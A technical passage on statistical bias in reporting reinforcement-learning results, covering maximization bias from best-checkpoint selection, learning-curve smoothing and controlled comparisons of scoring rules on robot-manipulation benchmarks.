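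The calculation assumes independent noise, but neighbouring results may share part of their luck. If every test uses the same starting positions, two policies saved shortly after one another will tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that the errors at any two points have correlation $\rho$. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and a separate part:

$$\hat p_j = p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j\right).$$

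The shared part $Z_0$ moves all the points together and averages zero, so the inflation is only $\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K\,\sigma$. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.045 to 0.032. The shared error still affects the score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Correlation is usually high between neighbouring tests and fades with distance. In an extreme case, 2,000 tests might consist of 200 blocks of ten identical results, which would produce the same inflation as 200 independent tests. Smoothing a curve also makes neighbouring points more alike. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* states Slepian's lemma, which says that if the differences between points are no more variable in one set of normally distributed estimates than in another, the first set's expected maximum is no higher. For a given noise level, positive correlation can therefore only reduce the inflation.

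The ceiling at 100% also limits the inflation. For one seed and 2,000 points, the bell curve gives an impossible average maximum of 1.018; the exact figure is 0.985. A policy with a true rate of 0.95 has a 7.7% chance of a perfect score in any test of 50 episodes. Over 200 tests it is almost certain to get one, so its inflation is 0.05, the most the ceiling allows. Averaging ten seeds keeps results further from the ceiling. At a true rate of 0.84 and 200 points, the exact inflation is then 0.043, close to the 0.045 in the table.

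The maximum is inflated less on a curve that is still rising than on a flat one because the early points are unlikely to produce the maximum. If only the last 50 of 200 points lie on the plateau, the relevant number is about $m_{50} = 2.25$ and the inflation falls to 0.037. This agrees with van Hasselt's conclusion that independent, identically distributed estimates are a worst case.

### Best average value and peak score

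The proof that the peak score is never lower than the best average value is short. Every result $Y_{s,j}$, from run $s$ at point $j$, is at most the maximum of its own run:

$$Y_{s,j} \le \max_i Y_{s,i}.$$

Averaging both sides over the $S$ runs gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Y_{s,j} \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \max_i Y_{s,i}.$$

The right-hand side is the peak score and doesn't depend on $j$. The inequality holds at every point, including the highest point of the merged curve, where the left-hand side is the best average value. The two scores are equal only if all runs reach their maximum at the same evaluation point.

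The best average value and the peak score can differ a great deal even without noise. Suppose one run has true success rates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 at three points in training, and another has 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The best average value is 0.55, which a user would get by stopping both runs at the second point or both at the third. The peak score is 0.9, which a user would get by stopping each run at its own best point.

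With noise, extra seeds also affect the two scores differently. On the flat curve at 0.84 with 200 points, the bell-curve estimate of the inflation in the best average value falls from 0.142 with one seed to 0.082 with three, 0.045 with ten and 0.014 with a hundred. The inflation of the peak score stays at 0.142 (0.123 in the exact calculation) for any number of seeds, because the score averages each run's maximum, and every maximum is inflated by the same expected amount.

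### How selection can reorder methods

If two methods are equally good, reporting the maximum favors the one with noisier results. In the earlier example, one method always solves eight of ten tasks and solves the other two 20% of the time, while the other method solves every task 84% of the time. With five episodes per task and ten seeds, the noise is 0.008 for the first and 0.016 for the second. Taking the maximum over 200 points raises the first method's result by about 0.02 and the second's by about 0.045, so the second appears more than two percentage points better. It would still appear better if the first method's true rate were 0.85.

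Noise also depends on the true success rate and is greatest at 0.50. With ten seeds and 200 points on the curve, taking the maximum raises the score of a method with a true rate of 0.50 on every task by about 0.06, but raises the score of a method at 0.95 by less than 0.03. Reporting the maximum therefore tends to favor the weaker method and make the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

The problem is worse when papers compare a maximum with an ordinary average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) describes two cases from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with little training time. The paper introducing the method CURL reported the best of ten evaluations during training. Under the same rule, DER, the baseline that CURL was meant to improve on, scored far above CURL's published results. The paper on another method, SUNRISE, took the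 best of eight settings separately for each game, with three runs per setting. To imitate this, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* gave DER a setting that changed nothing and took the best of eight. This showed that the scoring rule could explain much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this error "maximization bias" and warns that a method with more settings to tune gets a higher maximum for that reason alone. Trying more settings has the same effect as adding evaluation points, and a paper that reports the best setting at its best point takes the maximum over both.

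### Why the error bar doesn't warn the reader

The standard error reported with a best average value comes from the spread of the runs at the chosen point. It would be correct if the researcher had fixed the point in advance, but it doesn't account for the search through 200 points. Suppose all ten runs have a true rate of 0.84 and rollout noise is the only noise. The reported value would average 0.885, with a standard error of about 0.015. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side would contain the true rate in only about 1% of experiments, instead of 95%.

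Peak scores do even worse on this example. Each run's maximum is nearly always between 0.94 and 1.00, so the ten maxima agree closely. Their average would be 0.963 with a standard error of 0.005, putting it more than 20 standard errors above the true rate.

Real runs differ more, which widens the error bars and makes the loss of coverage smaller. With CARE's standard error of 0.051, an inflation of 0.045 would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 87%. If the researcher used the peak score, adding seeds would narrow the interval faster than it would reduce the inflation.

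### The case for reporting the best checkpoint

Researchers have a good reason to look for the best checkpoint, since policies do get worse during training. A policy learns from data it produces, so a bad update can lead to bad data and more bad updates. Zhang and colleagues report a method whose runs reached 97% success on average at closing a dishwasher but ended at 27%, a drop much too large to be test noise. A user who had saved the earlier policies would deploy one of those, so a score based on the end of training would understate the performance the user could get.

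Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far the latest policy falls below the best one so far during training. They trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, on seven simulated control tasks such as walking and landing a spacecraft, with 30 seeds per task. They estimated the true performance of every policy produced during training by running it from 500 starting states. Their measure of decline is 0 when the latest policy is the best so far, and 1 when it has fallen to the average of all policies so far or below. The median ranged from 0.02 on the landing task to 0.44 on one of the walking tasks.

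They compared the latest policy with one chosen on separate validation episodes, five per test, which took about a fifth of the training steps. The chosen policy was better in 66% of cases with little decline (below 0.25), 95% of cases with moderate decline and all cases with severe decline (0.75 or more). The last result partly follows from the definition of severe decline, which requires the latest policy to be close to or below the average, so almost any sensible choice would beat it. The 66% is stronger evidence because the latest policy is still close to the best when there is little decline. Choosing on recent training episodes requires no extra steps, but it worked less well than validation at every level of decline.

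But the advantage was often small. Echevarrieta and colleagues also scored each choice on a scale from 0, for the worst policy so far, to 1, for the best. They split training into three phases, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase. The latest policy had a median score above 0.75 in 20 of them, and the validated choice did in all 21. These results are for rewards on control tasks, and success rates in manipulation may behave differently.

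Some methods choose a checkpoint as part of training. The method in *For SALE* (2023) keeps a saved policy and replaces it when the current one does better on training episodes. It judges each policy by its worst result over a few episodes instead of its average, so it can stop testing as soon as one result is too low. The choice doesn't use the final test episodes, so the saved policy's score on them is a fair score for the whole procedure.

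*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues that "train $N$ times and keep the best" is a different method from "train once", and takes $N$ times as much computation. This answers a related defence, that a user could train several times and keep the best run. The best of ten runs is a single result for the new method, so measuring how well that method works would take several groups of ten runs.

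### Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes

The argument for deploying the best checkpoint doesn't justify reporting the result that led to its selection. In *WireCraft*, a benchmark for robots that handle wires and cables, Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues (2026) used the evaluation episodes themselves to choose checkpoints for policies trained on demonstrations of connector insertion. They call the resulting figures an "optimistic, best-observed estimate". They made the final choice among three checkpoints, each evaluated on 64 episodes. If all three had a true success rate of 60%, the best result would be about five percentage points too high on average.

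To avoid this bias, a researcher can pick the best checkpoint on one set of episodes, then run it on new episodes and report only the new result. Luck in the first set can still affect the choice, but it can't inflate the reported score, because the new episodes are independent of that choice. On the flat curve at 0.84, the average score is exactly 0.84, whatever the number of evaluation points.

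Retesting adds little computation, because only the winning policy needs a second test. Sodhani and colleagues ran 10,000 test episodes per training run. Another 500 for the chosen checkpoint would add 5% to that total and give its success rate a standard error of 0.016. But the new episodes need new starting positions, or a deterministic policy will repeat its earlier results.

Retesting the chosen policy gives an unbiased estimate of its true success rate, but this estimate tends to be lower than the true rate of the best policy on the curve, because the choice is sometimes wrong. Suppose that two checkpoints have true rates of 0.84 and 0.80, and that the noise in each test has a standard deviation of 0.05. The better checkpoint scores higher 71% of the time. The higher of the two scores averages 0.853, which is above either true rate, while the retest score of the chosen checkpoint averages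 0.829. A user who chooses a policy in the same way should expect an average success rate of 0.829.

Van Hasselt cites proofs that no unbiased estimate of the highest true value exists in general, and shows that using separate data for selection and evaluation can sometimes underestimate that value by more than the maximum overestimates it. Underestimating is usually safer for showing that a method beats a baseline, because a lead that remains despite the underestimate doesn't come from selection.

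Testing the best average value on fresh episodes removes the rollout noise, but the researcher still chose that evaluation point because these ten runs happened to do well there. A claim about the method also needs runs that were not used to choose the point. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* discusses a two-stage approach of this kind for settings, in which the researcher chooses a setting and then trains it again with new seeds. Cross-validation, which van Hasselt analyses in general form, requires no further training. With ten learning curves, the researcher finds the highest point of the average of nine, reads the tenth curve at that point, and repeats this until each curve has been left out once. The mean of the ten readings has no upward bias if the runs and their test episodes are independent.

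## What smoothing a learning curve changes

Smoothing a learning curve removes much of the noise that inflates its maximum, but each point on the smoothed curve averages the results of several policies instead of showing the result of one. The effect on a reported score depends on the type of average, its width and which point on the curve the researcher reports.

### Three kinds of moving average

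Let $Y_j$ be the result at evaluation point $j$, either for one run or for the mean over runs. The moving average described earlier is a trailing one, which uses the current result and the $w-1$ before it. A centred moving average uses $k$ results on each side, so its width is $w = 2k+1$:

$$\tilde Y_j = \frac{1}{2k+1}\sum_{i=-k}^{k} Y_{j+i}.$$

An exponential moving average has no fixed width. It multiplies the previous average by a weight $b$ between 0 and 1 and adds the newest result with weight $1-b$:

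$$E_j = b\,E_{j-1} + (1-b)\,Y_j, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

Because $E_0$ is zero, the first smoothed values are too low. With $b = 0.9$ and a first result of 0.50, $E_1$ is only 0.05. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (Movellan, 2015) shows that the weights used up to point $j$ add up to $1-b^j$, so dividing $E_j$ by that sum corrects the error. In the example, $0.05/0.1$ gives 0.50.

TensorBoard, a widely used program for plotting training results, once started the average at the first result instead of at zero. The GitHub user alexirpan (2017) pointed out in *Tensorboard smoothing is biased to initial values* that with $b = 0.95$ this gives the first result 19 times the weight of the second. If a method scores 0 at its first test and 0.80 at each of the next 20, the old rule gives 0.51 at the end, while the corrected average gives 0.78. A TensorBoard developer closed alexirpan's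 report in 2018, believing that a later change had fixed the problem.

### Noise and lag

If the noise at different evaluation points is independent, averaging $w$ results divides its variance by $w$. For the exponential average, a result that is $i$ points old has weight $(1-b)b^i$. Long after the start, the noise variance is therefore multiplied by

$$(1-b)^2\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} b^{2i} = \frac{1-b}{1+b}.$$

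Smoothing makes a learning curve lag. The results in a trailing window are on average $(w-1)/2$ points old. Movellan's *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing* gives the corresponding age for the exponential average, which is $b/(1-b)$ in the notation used here. If the original curve rises in a straight line, the smoothed curve trails it by exactly this number of points.

| Average | Noise left (standard deviation) | Lag in evaluation points |
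|---|---|---|
| Trailing, w = 10 | 32% | 4.5 |
| Trailing, w = 19 | 23% | 9 |
| Centred, w = 19 | 23% | 0 |
| Exponential, b = 0.9 | 23% | 9 |
| Exponential, b = 0.99 | 7% | 99 |

With $b = 0.9$, smoothing multiplies the variance by $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$ and the standard deviation by the square root of that, 0.23. Sodhani and colleagues test every 10,000 steps per task, so a lag of nine points is 90,000 steps per task.

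An exponential average has the same noise and lag as a trailing window of width $(1+b)/(1-b)$, which is 19 points when $b = 0.9$. Redding, in *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, prefers equal weights when the true value changes slowly compared with the noise. The choice makes no difference on a straight line, but the two averages respond differently to a sudden jump. After five points, the exponential average with $b = 0.9$ has covered 41% of the jump, against 26% for the 19-point window. After 19 points, the window has covered all of it and the exponential average 86%.

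Smoothing removes less noise when neighbouring results share it. If every pair of results in a ten-point window has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all the tests use the same starting positions, smoothing leaves 74% of the noise, compared with 32% for uncorrelated results. Smoothing doesn't reduce a lasting difference between two runs at all.

### What the plotting tools do

The same smoothing setting can have different effects in different programs. Weights & Biases, a service for recording and plotting training runs, now defaults to a time-weighted exponential average, which accounts for how densely the points lie along the horizontal axis. An older version of its documentation gives the ordinary exponential average as the default, with code that matches TensorBoard. The difference matters when one method is tested more often than another, because doubling the number of tests halves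 the ordinary average's lag in training steps. Movellan's time-based version avoids this by setting $b = e^{-\delta/\tau}$, where $\delta$ is the gap between two tests and $\tau$ is a fixed length of training.

Neptune's *Smoothing in charts* describes a smoothing window that is trailing by default and can be centred instead. A slider sets the width as a share of the points on the chart, up to 50%. At the maximum, a trailing window on a 200-point curve covers 100 points, so the smoothed curve lags by about 50 points, a quarter of the training run.

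OpenAI's Spinning Up, a teaching package for reinforcement learning, doesn't smooth curves by default, according to OpenAI's *Plotting Results*. When the user turns smoothing on, its plotting function, *def plot_data()*, applies a centred window to each run before combining the runs. An example in RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Plot Scripts* plots training success on the Fetch robot-arm tasks with a 500-episode window. The policy changes during those episodes, so their average isn't the success rate of any one policy.

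Ax, Meta's software for tuning experiments, can smooth a TensorBoard curve before using it. Meta's *Source code for ax.metrics.tensorboard* describes this as the same processing as TensorBoard's slider, but the code uses the setting as the weight on the newest result, while TensorBoard uses it as the weight on the past. A setting of 0.9 therefore leaves 90% of the noise in Ax and 23% in TensorBoard, so readers can't tell how much a paper smoothed its curves if it reports only "smoothing 0.9".

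### Improvement, collapse and the ends of the curve

Lag lowers the smoothed score of any method that is still improving. Suppose one method has levelled off at 0.80 while another is rising by 0.005 per evaluation point and has just reached 0.82. With $b = 0.9$, the first method's smoothed score is still 0.80, but the second's is $0.82 - 9 \times 0.005 = 0.775$, so smoothing reverses their order even without noise.

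A collapse shows up late for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues' dishwasher runs fell from 97% to 27% success. If such a fall happened between two tests, an exponential average with $b = 0.9$ would still be 68% five tests later and would take 22 tests to cover nine tenths of the drop. A brief failure may hardly show. One checkpoint that scores 0.24 among others at 0.84 lowers a ten-point average only to 0.78, which looks like ordinary noise. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about averages over time in general, and suggests reporting the worst performance late in training when occasional failures matter, as when a policy lands a helicopter.

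A centred moving average doesn't lag behind a straight-line trend, because it includes results from later in training. If a method's success rate jumps from 0 to 0.80 at point 100, an 11-point centred average starts to rise at point 95. On Sodhani and colleagues' schedule, those five points are 50,000 steps per task, so the method would seem to start learning that much earlier than it did. This doesn't matter if the plot is only meant to show the overall trend, but it is misleading when used to support a claim about how quickly a method learns.

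A centred average has no later results to use at the end of training, so Spinning Up and Neptune both shrink the window there. The last point of an 11-point curve therefore averages only six results and keeps 41% of the noise instead of 30%. Because its window includes no later results, it also trails a rising curve by 2.5 points. Trailing and exponential averages are noisiest at the start. For an exponential average with $b = 0.9$, Movellan's formula gives the fifth smoothed value the precision of 4.9 independent results, compared with 19 much later in the curve.

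### Error bands on smoothed curves

Smoothing each run before computing the spread between runs makes the error band narrower. Suppose that lasting differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.12, and that each run's results also vary independently from point to point with a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten runs, the standard error of the mean at one evaluation point is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2 + 0.10^2}{10}} \approx 0.049.$$

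Ten-point smoothing reduces the point-to-point variance to a tenth of its original value and lowers the standard error to 0.039. This makes the band a fifth narrower without any additional training or testing.

The narrower band is correct for the method's average over ten successive policies, but too narrow for its average at a single evaluation point. It is even less suitable for predicting the result of a single checkpoint from a new run, which would vary around the mean with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Computing the band from unsmoothed results and then smoothing its edges keeps the width at about 0.049, so a caption needs to give the order of the two steps.

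According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a band narrower than the fluctuations in the mean curve may be invalid. Smoothing can remove this warning sign by flattening the curve. Plotting the raw results as well keeps it visible, and Weights & Biases does this by default, with a faint line behind the smoothed one. Neptune, by contrast, hides its shaded range of minimum and maximum values when the user turns on manual smoothing.

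### Smoothing before or after combining seeds

When researchers average over seeds, they can smooth before or after. If $a_i$ is the weight on the result $i$ points back, then

$$\sum_i a_i\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Y_{s,j-i}\right) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\sum_i a_i\,Y_{s,j-i}\right),$$

because both steps only multiply by fixed numbers and add. This covers all three moving averages, including the correction for the first points, provided that every run has a result at the same points in training.

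The two orders can give different answers for a median or an interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Suppose four runs have two evaluation points each. One run scores 0.9 and then 0.3, another scores 0.3 and then 0.9, and the other two score 0.8 both times. Smoothing here means averaging the two points.

| Summary over runs | Combine runs, then smooth | Smooth runs, then combine |
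|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| IQM | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Highest run | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At each point, the median and the IQM leave out the run that is failing then. Smoothing each run before aggregating shows that two of the four runs succeed only 60% of the time on average. That order is therefore better for judging how reliable individual runs are, while aggregating first describes the typical run at a given moment.

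### The best value of a smoothed curve

Smoothing before taking the maximum greatly reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. On the flat curve from the previous section, with a true success rate of 0.84, ten seeds and 200 evaluation points, the highest average across the seeds was too high by about 0.045. A ten-point trailing window reduces the noise at each point from 0.016 to 0.005 and leaves 191 complete windows. If these windows were independent, the highest would be too high by 0.014 on average. Their overlap lowers this figure, but 20 of them don't overlap one another, and the highest of those 20 would be too high by nearly 0.010 on average. The inflation is therefore between these two values, at a little over 0.01.

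The order also matters in Ax, which can replace a curve with its running best, the highest value so far, and does so before smoothing. On the flat curve, the running best ends about 0.045 too high, and smoothing it changes almost nothing because the last ten values are nearly always the same. A running best also never falls, so it can't show a collapse.

The lag from smoothing can more than cancel the remaining inflation. If a method is still gaining half a percentage point per evaluation when training ends, its best average over ten evaluations is about two percentage points below its current success rate. For a method that has levelled off, the same score is about one percentage point too high, so comparing the two methods by this score favors the one that has stopped improving.

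When a centred smoothing window shrinks at the ends of a curve, the last few smoothed values average fewer points and are noisier. If the curve has plateaued, they are therefore more likely to be the maximum. Searching only complete windows for the maximum avoids this.

### The last-window mean

The last-window mean is the trailing moving average at the end of training. The researcher fixes its position and width in advance, so it doesn't involve taking a maximum. On the flat curve, the score averages exactly 0.84 whether there are 20 evaluation points or 2,000. With $w = 10$, its rollout noise is 0.005, the same as for any other complete window. It still lags by $(w-1)/2$ points, and a collapse near the end of training lowers it, which is appropriate if the score is meant to describe the final result of training.

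Published window widths vary. Joshi and colleagues use the last five epochs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the last 10% of the learning curve as an example window for measuring the level at which a method settles. In *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Beck, Vuorio and colleagues used the last 1% of the data for most of their benchmarks but the last 10% for ML10, a Meta-World suite that trains a policy on ten tasks and tests it on five new ones.

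On a curve with 200 evaluation points, a 1% window covers two points and a 10% window covers 20. With the rollout noise of the flat curve, the standard error would be 0.012 for the narrow window and 0.004 for the wide one. The wide window lags more, by 9.5 points instead of half a point. Beck and colleagues give no reason for the difference in window size, but their ML10 results came from only three seeds, compared with ten on their other Meta-World benchmark. A wider window would reduce the noise in each run's score, but it can't make up for having fewer runs.

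Using different windows for different benchmarks doesn't bias a comparison within one benchmark, as long as every method gets the same window. Choosing the width after seeing the curves can bias it. A researcher who tries the last 1%, 5% and 10% and keeps the one that most favors the new method is again taking a maximum, though over three strongly correlated values instead of 200.

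## Controlled comparisons of scoring rules

The inflation figures so far come from calculation. Researchers can measure a scoring rule's effect on real results by keeping the training method fixed and changing only how they score it. Comparing scores from different papers rarely isolates that effect. For example, *DataMIL* (2025) tested a method called STRAP on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and got different success rates from the original STRAP paper. The original reported the best of several checkpoints, while *DataMIL* tested only the last one. But the two papers also used different policy networks, and on one task, with five demonstrations for training, one network succeeded 38% of the time and the other almost never. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers how much of the difference came from the scoring rule.

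### Testing CARE ten times as often

Sodhani and colleagues scored CARE, PCGrad and Soft Modularization on MT10 under two testing schedules. Soft Modularization sends each task through its own mixture of modules in a shared network. Under both schedules, they trained for 2 million steps per task with ten seeds and reported the best average value. They tested the policies every 10,000 steps per task under the first schedule, which gave 200 evaluation points, and every 1,000 under the second, which gave 2,000.

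| Method | Score, 200 tests | Score, 2,000 tests | Rise | Expected rise from rollout noise | Expected rise if all spread between runs were temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 0.72 ± 0.022 | 0.75 ± 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Soft Modularization | 0.73 ± 0.043 | 0.78 ± 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| CARE | 0.84 ± 0.051 | 0.87 ± 0.054 | 0.03 | 0.011 | 0.035 |

The fifth column gives the result of the expected-maximum calculation for a flat curve with 500 independent episodes per point. The measured rises are two to four times as large as these calculated values.

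Real changes in the policies could explain part of the difference. The training code makes one update per step, so the slower schedule skips thousands of intermediate policies, some of which may be briefly better than the ones it tests. The published standard errors give a rough limit on this effect, because they include both lasting and temporary differences between runs. If all the differences were temporary and independent from one test to the next, the effect would produce the rises in the last column. CARE's rise is below that limit, but explaining it this way would require about three quarters of the variance between runs to be temporary. The other two rises exceed the limit. Policies saved close together also tend to perform alike, so the effect is probably smaller than the limit.

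Chance could account for the rest. Sodhani and colleagues don't say whether both scores for a method come from the same ten runs. If they come from separate runs, the standard errors of the three rises are about 0.04, 0.07 and 0.07, and every rise is smaller than its standard error. If they come from the same runs, the 2,000 tests presumably include the original 200, so the score couldn't have fallen. Rounding to two decimals adds an uncertainty of up to 0.01 to each rise. The rises are in the direction the theory predicts, but the results are too imprecise to distinguish a typical rise of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

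The three methods rank in the same order on both schedules. But PCGrad scores 0.75 with 2,000 tests, above Soft Modularization's 0.73 with 200. A researcher who tested PCGrad on the faster schedule and copied Soft Modularization's score from a paper that used the slower one would therefore get the order wrong. Testing on the faster schedule also takes up to 15 million simulator steps per run, with 50 episodes of up to 150 steps per test, compared with 20 million for training.

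### Peak and last-five scores in BiGym 2.0

Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by calculating two scores from the same test results. They trained four methods on nine household tasks, with a separate policy for each task and three runs per method. ACT and Diffusion Policy imitate human demonstrations. CQN-AS and DEAS combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but CQN-AS also practises in the simulator, while DEAS learns only from the recorded data. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each run, on 100 episodes each.

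The table gives the peak score first and the mean of the last five checkpoints second, both in percent.

| Task | ACT | Diffusion Policy | CQN-AS | DEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a box | 71.7 / 61.3 | 18.3 / 9.9 | 55.0 / 47.6 | 26.7 / 13.7 |
| Reach with either hand | 83.3 / 80.6 | 87.0 / 83.7 | 28.3 / 18.9 | 85.7 / 79.3 |
| Reach with both hands | 33.0 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 26.8 | 10.7 / 2.9 | 40.0 / 33.8 |
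| Close a drawer | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Open a drawer | 94.3 / 92.3 | 99.3 / 98.1 | 93.3 / 89.1 | 90.7 / 78.7 |
| Move one plate | 70.0 / 60.1 | 67.3 / 61.7 | 53.3 / 48.2 | 34.7 / 26.8 |
| Move two plates | 46.0 / 38.7 | 23.3 / 18.5 | 30.7 / 21.1 | 4.0 / 2.1 |
| Close a dishwasher | 100.0 / 93.3 | 60.3 / 50.9 | 100.0 / 78.1 | 97.0 / 27.2 |
| Load cups | 68.0 / 55.6 | 63.7 / 51.3 | 59.3 / 46.9 | 11.0 / 5.9 |
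| Mean | 74.0 / 67.9 | 61.1 / 55.7 | 59.0 / 50.3 | 54.4 / 40.8 |

Peak scores exceed last-five scores by a mean of 5.5 percentage points for Diffusion Policy, 6.1 for ACT, 8.7 for CQN-AS and 13.6 for DEAS. The four methods' mean scores rank in the same order under both rules, but the margins between them change. Diffusion Policy leads CQN-AS by 2.1 points on peak scores and 5.4 on last-five scores.

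On individual tasks, three pairs of methods rank differently on peak scores than on last-five scores. At moving one plate, ACT leads Diffusion Policy by 70.0 to 67.3 on peak scores but trails by 60.1 to 61.7 on last-five scores. The standard errors of those last-five scores are about 1 point for ACT and 4 for Diffusion Policy, so the data don't show which method is better. ACT and DEAS also swap places by small margins at reaching with either hand. The third reversal, at closing the dishwasher, is much larger. DEAS beats Diffusion Policy by 37 points on peak scores but loses by 24 on last-five scores.

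Noise alone can make the best score higher than the last-five mean. At a true success rate of 50%, the score from a 100-episode test has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true rate stays constant across 20 independent tests, the best score is on average about 9 points too high. The last-five mean is unbiased, so the expected gap between the two scores is also about 9 points. The gap is smaller at success rates closer to 0 or 100%. The next table repeats the calculation for eight of the tasks, using each last-five score as the true success rate. It leaves out the dishwasher task, where every episode starts from the same state and the formula for independent episodes doesn't apply.

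| Method | Mean gap expected from noise | Measured mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| CQN-AS | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| DEAS | 5.7 | 6.6 |

Noise could therefore produce mean gaps of about the measured size, although this doesn't prove that it did. Zhang and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same 100 seeds, so the checkpoints probably shared some of their luck, and some policies may still have been improving. Both effects would reduce the part of the gaps that noise can explain, and the rest may reflect real changes in performance. Some gaps are also too large for noise to explain, such as DEAS's 13-point gap at picking up the box, which is about twice the calculated value.

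DEAS fell from 97.0% to 27.2% on the dishwasher task, which accounts for nearly 8 of the 13.6 points in its mean gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to a real decline late in training. But all episodes start from one fixed state, so a slight change in the robot's movement could turn nearly every success into a failure. The fall may therefore exaggerate how much skill the policies lost.

Researchers can recalculate the noise part of a gap for another benchmark. For instance, it would be about twice as large with 25 episodes per checkpoint instead of 100. They can't recalculate the part caused by real decline, which depends on the method and the task. The gap for DEAS is zero on closing a drawer and 70 points on closing a dishwasher. An MT10 policy learns ten tasks at once, so a decline on one may coincide with progress on another. The BiGym 2.0 results can't show how often that happens.

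### Rules between the best and the last checkpoint

Some researchers average several good checkpoints or search only part of the training run. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes averaging the best few checkpoints from the final phase of training as more stable than reporting the single best one.

Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, averaged the ten best test results. They trained a simulated arm on a few hundred pick-and-place tasks and specified each new task with one demonstration and a written instruction. In their main experiment, they tested each of three runs every 10,000 steps on 102 new tasks, with two attempts per task. This gave 80 to 90 evaluation points. They averaged the runs at each point, selected the set $J$ of the ten points with the highest averages,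 and reported

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in J}\bar Y_j.$$

On a flat curve with 85 independent points, the highest average would be too high by 2.44 times the noise of one point, and the mean of the top ten by 1.65 times. Using the mean of the top ten therefore keeps about two thirds of the inflation. Yu and Mooney's method scored 25.8% under this rule. Each evaluation point combines 612 attempts, so the noise is at most 1.8 percentage points and the inflation at most about 3. They describe the score as based on 6,120 attempts, which would give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points if the ten evaluation points had been fixed in advance. The possible selection error is about five times as large. It hardly affects their comparison with a policy that received only a demonstration, which scored 20.8%, because the rule would inflate both scores by nearly the same amount.

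*Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores policies by reward, taking the best of the last five checkpoints in each run and averaging over five runs. It recommends this rule because the results depend less on the exact length of training and usually have smaller error bars. Taking a maximum normally shrinks error bars, but it also inflates scores. For independent, normally distributed results, the best of five has 67% of the standard deviation of a single result, but is too high on average by 1.16 single-result standard deviations. The paper acknowledges that its scores can exceed previously published ones, and it re-ran most of the competing methods under the same rule.

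In *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020) tested eight saved policies from each run for 100 episodes each and used the best one. They found that the training error and the error on unseen human recordings were both poor guides to how well a policy played. The error on unseen recordings rose during training even as the policies collected more reward. They concluded that choosing a policy requires running the candidates in the game.

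In *SOAR*, Xin, Han and colleagues (2026) averaged the five highest test results of each run, testing every 200 training epochs. On Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, they trained for 3,000 epochs, which allows about 15 tests. On Meta-World they trained for 1,000 epochs, which allows about five, so the "top five" are nearly all the tests and the score is close to a plain average over training.

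The table compares these rules on a flat curve with independent noise. It gives inflation in standard deviations of one test result, except for Yu and Mooney, where the unit is the standard deviation of one point on the merged curve.

| Rule | Used by | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20, per run | Zhang and colleagues (peak score) | 1.87 |
| Best ten of 85, on the merged curve | Yu and Mooney | 1.65 |
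| Best of eight, per run | Amiranashvili and colleagues | 1.42 |
| Best of the last five, per run | *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning* | 1.16 |
| Best five of 15, per run | Xin and colleagues, on Adroit | 1.03 |
| All five of five, per run | Xin and colleagues, on Meta-World | 0 |
| Last five | Zhang and colleagues (main score) | 0 |

Adding seeds reduces the inflation of Yu and Mooney's score, as it does for the best average value, because Yu and Mooney also average over runs before selecting. It doesn't reduce the inflation from rules that select within each run.

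### Choosing checkpoints on a looser success condition

In WireCraft, Zhu and colleagues used an easier success condition to choose checkpoints for the connector-insertion task. "Reach" requires the robot to bring the connector within 2 cm of the socket, and "insert" requires it to seat the connector. They made their final choice from the three checkpoints with the highest reach rates during training. They measured both rates for each checkpoint on the same 64 episodes.

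| Policy | Checkpoint (training steps) | Reach | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25,000 | 43.8% | 3.1% |
| ACT | 40,000 | 54.7% | 9.4% |
| ACT | 100,000 | 60.9% | 29.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 140,000 | 29.7% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 190,000 | 35.9% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 200,000 | 37.5% | 20.3% |

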